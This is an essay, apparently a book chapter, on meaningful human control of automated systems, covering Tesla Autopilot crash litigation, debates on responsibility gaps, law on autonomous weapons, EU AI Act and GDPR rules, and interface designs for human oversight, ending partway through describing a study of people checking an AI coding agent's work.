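On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

McGee told the emergency operator at once that he had not been looking. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists facts that both sides accepted before the trial. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that he was responsible for stopping at signs. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed limit, and about a minute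 before the crash the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. Both sides also accepted that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

Other agreed facts concern what Tesla could have done earlier. According to the manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane country roads like this one. In three months McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and carry on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. On the final drive the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it gave McGee no audible warning and did not engage its emergency brakes.

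In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The percentages help a court divide damages, but they are a poor guide to moral responsibility, which does not have to add up to 100%. If two people each carelessly leave a different gate open and a child gets through both, neither person is only half to blame.

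The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had geofencing to stop drivers from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that none of these features was standard in 2019. Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made, and the Chamber says that no car of that year could have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more unnecessary braking, which might lead the car behind to crash. It also warns that companies that fear verdicts like this one may leave out new safety features.

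This is a serious argument about the braking and perhaps about the camera. It is weaker on geofencing. According to the court's order, Autopilot already restricted its speed to 45 miles per hour away from highways, so the car could evidently distinguish highways from other roads. Tesla also would not have needed a new sensor to detect 23 strikeouts.

Causation is the plaintiffs' weak point. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. One of them still attributed the collision to McGee's complacency and his confusion about what Autopilot could do. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Flemisch and colleagues use Autopilot as an example of an "unsafe valley" of automation,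 in which a car does so much of the driving that people have trouble staying in control, though they must still pay full attention. McGee may have been reckless and also had this trouble staying in control.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla does not deserve punishment, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow, since a company can behave very badly and still contribute less to a crash than the driver. Whether $200 million in punitive damages is proportionate is a separate question. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at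 least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

Prosecutors did not charge the company in the Tempe case, but a civil jury in the Florida case made the manufacturer pay damages. If a system's design lets its manufacturer see misuse, the manufacturer has some control over that misuse and so bears some responsibility for it.

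### Do responsibility gaps exist, and do they matter?

In both crashes, many people could be held responsible, which supports those who doubt that responsibility gaps are common. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places the philosophical positions between two poles. "Fatalists" such as Matthias think the gap cannot be closed, while "deflationists" think existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty.

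*The Start Button Problem* (2025) denies that Sparrow's case contains a gap, because the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon. The condition of control therefore still holds, and the commander can be to blame when the weapon kills the wrong person. This is right about control over the activation, but moral responsibility also requires knowledge. If thorough tests had shown that the weapon could recognise ambulances, and it then destroyed one for a reason nobody could have foreseen, the commander's free choice would not be enough for blame. A designer who accepted this view would concentrate on the moment before activation, making sure that the commander knows how the weapon tends to fail and has a real option to leave it switched off.

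Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but think some are tolerable. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports John Danaher's argument that gaps can even be desirable because they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might be glad to leave the choice to a machine. On this view, designers need not involve a person in every decision, and a fund could compensate victims without proof of fault.

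The relief may be partly an illusion, though, because somebody decided how the machine would weigh age against the chance of survival, just as somebody decided how much a cyclist's injury would count in the overtaking example. Handing the choice to the machine moves it to that person, who may never meet a patient. Danaher's argument is most convincing where people have openly debated and accepted the rule beforehand, so that the doctor is spared the guilt but there are still people who can explain and defend the rule.

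A responsibility gap might also close when someone volunteers to answer for the harm. Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher who worked on Baum and colleagues' account of AI agents, argued in 2022 that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, even after the event. By answerable he means owing an explanation, and he rejects the idea that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance. The distinction is valuable because people who volunteered for punishment would become moral crumple zones. For designers, it implies that a named person must be able to find out what the system did and why, since they could not otherwise give the explanation they promised.

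Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) think the debate should focus on control gaps rather than responsibility gaps, which they believe do not exist. In their view, some harms are blameless, as many accidents are, and blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. A control gap exists when a machine's control over its own behaviour falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate, so that it poses more risk than is morally acceptable.

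This fits the Uber case well. Software that made no provision for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk had a control gap on every trip, including those when nobody was hurt. Better software would have helped Herzberg more than a clearer assignment of blame. The design advice is to make the machine respond properly to the reasons that matter, which is close to the tracking condition. It also brings meaningful control closer to ordinary safety engineering, which already aims to reduce risk to an acceptable level.

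But somebody has to decide what risk is "acceptable" for pedestrians to bear for the sake of a test programme, and Herzberg had no say in that decision. Accountability also still matters when nobody is to blame for a death. If a hospital's software met every reasonable standard and a patient still died because of its ranking, her family could fairly ask why. If the designer had thought only about the level of risk, there might be nobody able to tell them.

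## What does the law require of human control?

Prosecutors and courts dealt with the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo after people had died. Other legal rules apply earlier, while engineers are designing a system or somebody is using it. Several of these require human control, but the kind of control they require differs.

### Drivers and their vehicles

Article 8(5) of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic provides that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle" or guide his animals. This requires only effective control, and in 1968 a designer could satisfy it with reliable steering and brakes. A bank robber who weaves expertly through traffic complies with Article 8(5), though he breaks Article 7, which forbids behaviour likely to endanger people.

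Automation made the rule harder to apply, and governments have amended the Convention twice. Since 2016, a system that influences how a car drives has complied if it meets the UN's technical regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off. An off switch can therefore satisfy the text of the Convention even if the driver has only half a second to use it. Since 2022, a self-driving car has counted as having a driver if it meets national technical rules and national law on its operation. The Convention thus lets national lawmakers decide what replaces the driver's control.

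Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles comes much closer to requiring meaningful control. It requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres when it cannot continue by itself. The vehicle must propose those manoeuvres, send the data the supervisor needs to judge them, and refuse an instruction that would endanger people. If it cannot avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age. Keeping the vehicle in its lane with little effort would not require most of these features.

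### What the law of war leaves to judgement

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars may be fought, contains no article on "human control" of weapons, but three of its rules are hard to follow without it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge near a village. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so the commander has to establish that the enemy army uses the bridge or is about to. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires the commander to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

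A machine can help with distinction, particularly when the target, such as a radar, gives off a recognisable signal. Proportionality is harder to automate. The advantage of destroying the bridge depends on the commander's plan, and if the enemy takes another road an hour after launch, the advantage may disappear while the danger to the village stays the same. Even with perfect information, someone must decide how much civilian harm would be excessive, and the law sets no numerical threshold.

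These duties fall on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". However, the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argued in 2020 that the law of war does not require human judgement as such, and that insisting on it might cause more unlawful deaths if a weapon obeyed the rules more reliably than soldiers do. His argument is strong for narrow tasks such as recognising a radar, but weaker for proportionality, because there is no agreed correct answer against which to measure the machine's reliability.

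At the UN talks in September 2026, the delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, according to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate derived this requirement from existing rules under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. The law does not require a person to steer the weapon, but the commander does need effective control over its effects, and that control must serve an aim that takes the villagers into account. The designer therefore has to provide a weapon with known effects and with limits that the commander can set, such as where it may go and for how long.

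### The Geneva text

Governments have been trying to turn these general duties into rules for autonomous weapons through negotiations in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December draft from the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

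The draft was unusually specific about design. States were to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area, and the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself, and to ensure that people could deactivate it in time or that it could destroy or disable itself. The draft also called for understandable interfaces, training, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

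Much of the argument in the final session, in September 2026, was about word order. The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could be read as requiring continuous human control. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human, while Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require. Pakistan had explained the two terms a year earlier, according to the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Judgement meant deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful, and control meant being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping the attack. On this account, a person with judgement but no control can recognise a mistake and still be unable to act on it.

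Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. The objection is sound for weapons that must react within seconds, because a person would respond too late. But a drone that circles over a district for six hours leaves plenty of time for a person to intervene.

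The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair presented it to governments the following week and said its elements included a requirement of control and human judgement and measures to ensure that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Hankyoreh 21 compared the report with a draft from June and found that it no longer included the limit on the number of engagements or a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The United States had called that ban redundant, and Israel had argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm, based on the information available before an attack. Austria replied that the ban fully reflected existing duties and that nobody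 had objected to it before.

The final report also lacks an earlier requirement that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December draft had already omitted this wording, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for its return. It was back by June, but the group then dropped it again. The deletion matters to a designer because traceability would have required a record from which investigators could reconstruct what the weapon did. An inquiry into a wrongful death could hardly proceed without such a record, even if a commander interested only in hitting targets might not need it.

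The rules may apply to much more than the weapon itself. The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a military network this combination may change from one attack to the next. A sensor could count as part of a weapon just because it may supply a target. Its designer might then face a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

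None of this is binding yet. On 21 November 2026, governments at the Convention's review conference agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the result will be legally binding. ThePrint had reported in March that Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law was enough. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), had considered the September report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it regretted how much the report left out.

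The Red Cross still uses the older vocabulary. On 18 November, the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Six days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

The ICRC had set out its detailed demands in August, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not seriously risk unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That would rule out a civilian bus, which may be a lawful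 target while it carries troops in the morning but may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon. A designer can build this restriction into the target profile, the set of features by which a weapon recognises what it may attack. The weapon would then need to recognise a tank, which is easier than working out what a bus is being used for.

### The American formula

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, still requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the judgement may come before launch.

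The directive sets stricter engineering requirements than this phrase suggests. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operators intend, or else stop or request further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to easily understand its interface, see its status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon also requires realistic testing against adaptive opponents, and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding.

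Most of these provisions protect effective control, because they keep the weapon doing what its users intend. The moral part comes mainly from another clause, which requires the people who authorise or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. A designer could meet the technical requirements without knowing anything about proportionality, but a commander has to understand it to follow the law of war. The directive is only department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without other countries' consent.

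### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" civilian systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The Act's high-risk uses include software that ranks patients in emergency departments, so the nurse in the sepsis example would be one of the people Article 14 is meant to equip for oversight.

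Under its fourth paragraph, the system must enable her to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- She must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. If it often misses sepsis in older patients, the provider has to tell the hospital in a form that reaches her.
- She must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest clause, because a provider might try to satisfy it with a warning on the screen, and people can know about a bias without overcoming it.
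- She must be able to interpret the output correctly. A patient in ninth place may be less urgent than eight others and still too ill to wait.
- She must be able to decide not to use the software in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The provider therefore has to let her move a patient up the list.
- She must be able to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. A blank screen in a full waiting room would not be safe, so the designer has to provide a fallback, such as a list that staff can reorder by hand.

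The hospital could still undermine all this by giving her ten seconds per patient. Article 26 partly addresses the problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

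In Article 14, "effectively" covers much of what other writers call "meaningful". In the engineering sense, the nurse's control could be effective even if it only shortened the queue, as the hospital wanted. Under Article 14, oversight must also aim to protect the patient's health and rights, whatever the hospital wants. This requirement is similar to the tracking condition, but it applies to human oversight rather than to every response of the software. Sterz and colleagues use "effective" in much the same way.

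Article 14 does less to secure tracing. A nurse may understand the software and have the power to overrule it even though no one has settled who must answer for the ranking. Other articles help by requiring automatic logs and by giving people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. A designer who read only Article 14 might leave out what the hospital needs to give that explanation.

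Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Decisions without a human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, addresses control through the rights of the person affected by a decision. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

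A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on everything the computer proposes. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in 2018 with guidelines that require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Regulators of consumer credit thus already use the word "meaningful", which diplomats struggle to agree on for weapons.

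In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman whose bank had refused her a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because Article 22 would not apply to the agency and the bank might not have the information to explain the score.

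A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rule just by leaving the final step to its customer. It has to find out how customers use its output, and the system may need a way for people to challenge a score. In a related Austrian case in February 2025, the Court added that the person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

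Article 22 is almost the reverse of the Vienna Convention's rule for drivers. It requires that someone be able to hear the applicant's reasons and act on them, which is a large part of meaningful control, even if the bank's decisions become slower and no more accurate. It does not require the bank to predict defaults well or the human reviewer to improve the prediction.

### Another meaning of "effective control"

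Lawyers also use "effective control" to describe a state's control over an armed group, rather than a person's control over a machine. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for violations of humanitarian law by the contras, rebels it had armed and financed, only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. General support was not enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court of Justice reaffirmed its own test in 2007.

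The effective control test determines when a state is responsible for what other *people* do. A government could have effective control of a militia whose drones hit the wrong houses. The test would not apply if the government ran its own drones, even if it ran them perfectly. A contract or treaty that uses "effective control" for a machine should therefore define the phrase.

### Is "meaningful" too vague for law?

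The usual objection to "meaningful human control" as a legal standard is that the phrase is too vague to show what it requires. On this view, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an officer's control was not meaningful, and each government could adopt the phrase without changing its practice. The Geneva talks partly support this objection. Panama's delegate called human control the result of more than ten years of discussion and neither new nor vague, but Russia, which agreed that human control matters, wanted each state to choose its form. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the phrase "control and human judgment" on the understanding that it created no new legal standard.

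However, a vague legal term can still be usable. "Excessive" civilian harm and "feasible" precautions are also vague, and armies train their officers to apply them. Human Rights Watch told the Geneva group in January 2026 that how a text characterises control matters more than which term it uses. This seems right for a treaty, which governments can supplement with manuals and technical standards. It is less convincing for a criminal charge, because people should be able to know beforehand what they can go to prison for.

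Jonathan Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make the phrase usable by combining earlier proposals into five elements. Suppose an officer plans to send an autonomous drone to find and destroy radars. *Awareness* means that she understands the drone and the place where it will operate. Kwik lists three ways this can fail: ignorance of the system, automation bias, and too little knowledge of the surroundings. *Weaponeering* means choosing a suitable weapon and way of using it, perhaps with a smaller warhead. *Context control* means shaping the circumstances, for example by confining the drone for half an hour to a valley that has no airport.

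Awareness and context control let her *predict* what the drone will do. *Accountability* depends on all the others, because it is hard to blame her for a result she could not have foreseen. This order helps a designer see that a missing time limit weakens prediction and therefore accountability.

The framework replaces one broad question with several that people can investigate, such as whether operators can name the conditions in which the drone mistakes an airport radar for a military one. It does not set a standard for how good a prediction must be. An officer who cared only about destroying radars would also want the first four elements, so in Kwik's scheme much of meaningful control is effective control. The law of war adds that she must predict harm to civilians as well as success against radars, and that somebody must answer for both.

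Better definitions may not be enough to secure agreement, though. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Russia, India and Israel complained in September that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. The next day, a University of Nottingham representative offered definitions, including traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. The group deleted the terms anyway, so vagueness was probably not the only reason some governments disliked them.

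## What must the interface give the person in control?

Under the Geneva draft, the Pentagon's directive and the EU's AI Act, people should understand the systems they oversee, but the designer decides what the screen shows. Boardman and Butcher's six dimensions of human control offer more guidance. As Boardman and McNeish restate them, a person needs freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do.

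### The six dimensions in an emergency department

In the earlier example, a nurse uses software that ranks waiting patients. If the hospital measures efficiency by the average wait and the time she spends on each patient, an efficient screen would put one name at the top beside a large "call" button, because considering alternatives takes time. For meaningful control, she must also be free to call somebody else, send a patient straight to a doctor or ignore the ranking, even if the queue grows.

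She must also be able to change what the software does. An efficient interface would let her correct mistakes that slow the queue, such as a patient listed twice. Boardman and McNeish point out that people can also change a system's behaviour beforehand by setting bounds. The nurse might set a rule that nobody with fever and confusion waits longer than ten minutes, whatever this does to the average wait. An efficient design allows enough time for a typical patient, but meaningful control requires enough for an unusual one, so she should be able to keep a decision open while she examines someone.

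To help the nurse understand the situation, an efficient display would show each patient's pulse, temperature and expected treatment time. For meaningful control, she also needs to know that a woman in the corner is alone and speaks no English, because nobody may notice if the woman gets worse. To help the nurse understand the system, an efficient display would show whether the software is running and its data are current. Meaningful control also requires her to know where each figure came from and which patients the software tends to misjudge. Efficient control requires a forecast of the queue, but for meaningful control the nurse also has to foresee what will happen to the man in ninth place if she does nothing, and whether a new symptom would move him up.

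A hospital that included deaths from sepsis in its cost function would want most of these additions too. It would have less reason to provide information that helps only afterwards, such as an explanation that helps the patient's family understand the ranking.

### Four ways to narrow a choice

Boardman and Butcher describe four ways a person's freedom of choice can be restricted. The software may restrict it directly, by giving the nurse no way to move a patient up, or through information, by letting her move anybody but showing her details only for the top three. Culture restricts it if her colleagues treat overruling the software as a sign of incompetence, and workload restricts it if forty people are waiting.

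A designer can remove the first two restrictions. The hospital is mainly responsible for culture and workload, but the interface also affects them. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes six, a busy nurse will accept more of them. A screen that turns red whenever she departs from the ranking will probably discourage her from doing so. Someone who wanted only speed might add both features deliberately.

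### Control by design and control in use

Boardman and Butcher also use a scheme from iPRAW (2019), an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons. It crosses two kinds of control with two things that a person needs:

| | Situational understanding | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Control by design** | The system lets people monitor it and its surroundings. | The system lets people intervene and requires their input at certain steps. |
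| **Control in use** | People monitor the system and its surroundings. | People have the authority to intervene and are accountable for what they do. |

A gap in any cell can make the others ineffective. For example, a weapon may have an excellent stop button (control by design), but the only officer allowed to press it may be absent (a failure of control in use). In a statement to the Geneva talks, iPRAW added that the same function may need different kinds of control in different contexts. A counterattack, for instance, would require someone to understand the situation at the source of the enemy fire and make a legal judgement before force was used.

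The scheme does not treat time separately. In a working paper, the ICRC (2019) listed it among three requirements for an operator who supervises a weapon: situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical control for intervening.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a review for UNIDIR, draws on the technical literature and eight expert interviews. It adopts three requirements from earlier research: people must be able to monitor a system's status (observability), understand how it behaves (predictability) and influence it (directability). "Observability" has a looser meaning here than in control theory, because the rank test used there cannot establish whether a tired operator will understand a screen.

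Some of her examples concern ordinary efficiency. Operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera", so designers removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw to let the operators concentrate on where to look. Other examples show how an interface can leave people with almost no control. In 2003, American Patriot missile systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and the operators, who lacked adequate training, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

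Puscas warns that a demand for "readily understandable" interfaces can lead designers to hide a system's complexity without reducing it. She also cites the engineer Mary Cummings, who worries that a remote interface can act as a "moral buffer" between operators and the people they harm, particularly if it looks like a video game. Designers would have no reason to address this buffer if they cared only about accurate shooting.

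### Limits, forces and doubt

Ecological displays show people the limits within which they can act. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed the approach in the early 1990s for systems such as power plants, where operators have to handle events that designers did not foresee. An ecological display shows all the options that satisfy the constraints and leaves the choice to the operator, whereas an optimiser calculates the one option that scores best on a given measure.

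*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a similar aviation display that highlights constraints at nearby airports instead of recommending an airport. A pilot who has to divert could see that one runway is too short and another airport has fog. If a passenger is having a heart attack, the pilot can then choose among the remaining airports by their distance from a hospital. But if the designer has left out a constraint, a dangerous airport will look just like a safe one.

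In haptic shared control, a person and a machine steer with the same wheel or stick. A motor turns the wheel towards the angle that the automation has calculated, with a torque of

T = k(θ* − θ)

where θ* is the calculated angle, θ is the actual one and k is the stiffness. The driver feels the difference immediately and can push back. With a stiffness of 0.2 newton-metres per degree, a disagreement of ten degrees produces 2 newton-metres, which is easy to overcome. At ten times that stiffness the driver has to overcome 20 newton-metres, and a weaker driver may lose. If the automation keeps to the lane better than the driver does, a designer who wants to minimise lane error will choose a high k. Meaningful control sets an upper limit on it, because the driver may be steering around a child whom the cameras have missed. Drivers can tell from the wheel where the automation is steering but not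 why, so the technique suits proximal reasons better than distal ones.

Uncertainty displays help people judge how far to trust an output. Puscas reports studies in which such information improved performance, including when people had to take over from a system. But she doubts that a figure such as an 87% probability that a target is legitimate would help an operator much, and asks what the remaining 13% means.

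The threshold formula from the discussion of signal detection shows why her question matters. Suppose the other 13% is the chance that the target is a decoy, and hitting a decoy is a tenth as bad as missing a hostile aircraft. The officer should then fire if the probability that the target is hostile is above about 9%. If the 13% is instead the chance that the target is an airliner, and destroying one is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is about 91% and the officer should hold fire. The display should therefore show what else the target might be. It should also warn the officer when conditions differ from those in the tests, since a score of 87% is informative only if about 87 of every 100 targets with that score turn out to be hostile.

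### Advice that leaves room for disagreement

Many decision aids recommend one answer and then explain why it is right. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this "recommend and defend" and contrasts it with Evaluative AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller. An evaluative system shows evidence for and against several hypotheses and leaves the judgement to the user. It might show the nurse that a patient's fever and confusion point to sepsis but his normal blood pressure counts against it, and how well the same signs fit a urinary infection. Palod and colleagues' results with two-sided arguments modestly support this idea.

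Other designs make people decide before they see any advice. The nurse would enter her own ranking of two patients before the software showed its ranking. This step is a cognitive forcing function, which *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in aviation and medicine. This step interrupts automatic acceptance and lets her compare her own judgement with the software's, so that a disagreement prompts a second look.

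According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make separate decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, three kinds of forcing function failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, especially among participants who do not much enjoy thinking hard. The most effective forcing functions also tend to frustrate people the most. A hospital would probably do better to use them for a few serious decisions than for every patient.

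People also need a way to dispute particular claims in the software's reasoning. Many interfaces offer only "accept" and "reject", so a nurse who thinks the software has the right patient but the wrong reason cannot say so. An interface could instead let her mark the claim she disputes. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such systems on computational argumentation, in which a program represents claims as a network where some support or attack others, and calculates how well each hypothesis holds up. If the nurse attacks the claim that a blood-pressure reading is reliable, every conclusion that rests on it becomes weaker. The paper is a position paper and does not test whether people would use such a system.

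The interface should also make dissent visible to others. If the officer on the Vincennes who had doubts could have attached "possible airliner" to the track on the shared screen, the captain might still have ignored the note, but it would have stayed in front of him until someone dealt with it. It would also have left a record for the inquiry, though this would not have improved the ship's aim.

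### Three months with eight tutors

Most tests of these techniques last about an hour. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students solved exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. Together, the tutors had to read at least 40 conversations a week, while the students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the term.

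The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors used five-point scales to rate how stimulating and tolerable the work was, how much mastery and autonomy it gave them, and how much it connected them with other people.

In the first workshop, tutors called the task boring and tedious, and seven of the eight raised doubts about whether their comments had any effect. In week 9, the researchers added five features to the interface:

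- a filter for choosing which conversations to read, for example by length
- a way to save conversations for later
- an inbox with responses to the tutors' comments
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students

They also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments, so that it would explain less context and give less revealing hints.

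Seven tutors valued the filter, and five valued the new contact with their colleagues. Between the workshops, ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for one. But seven tutors' ratings of how connected the work was to other people stayed the same or fell. Faas and colleagues suggest that the sharing page made them notice how little contact they had. All eight tutors still said the impact of their comments was unclear. They were working largely without feedback on what their comments did, and better screens could not make up for an assistant that changed only once.

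The tutors also lacked a standard for what the assistant ought to do, which Faas and colleagues call a normative gap. One tutor noticed having criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Even with a perfect understanding of the situation and the system, the tutors would not have known how much help a student should get. An interface can display the current standard and show where tutors disagree, but the teaching team has to decide what the standard should be.

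A screen can also mislead people about their job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the earlier workshops behind the study, where one participant knew the task was to oversee an AI but slipped back into grading exams because of how the answers looked. Two groups therefore left out an accept-or-reject decision for each test.

The study had only eight tutors, who used the new interface for about three weeks. There was no comparison group and all the changes came at once, so the filter, the altered assistant or something else could have caused the rise in mastery. More importantly, the study measured how tutors experienced their work but not whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and the study has no data on that.

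### Busy but not checking

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people caught errors. Each of the 36 participants did six short Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

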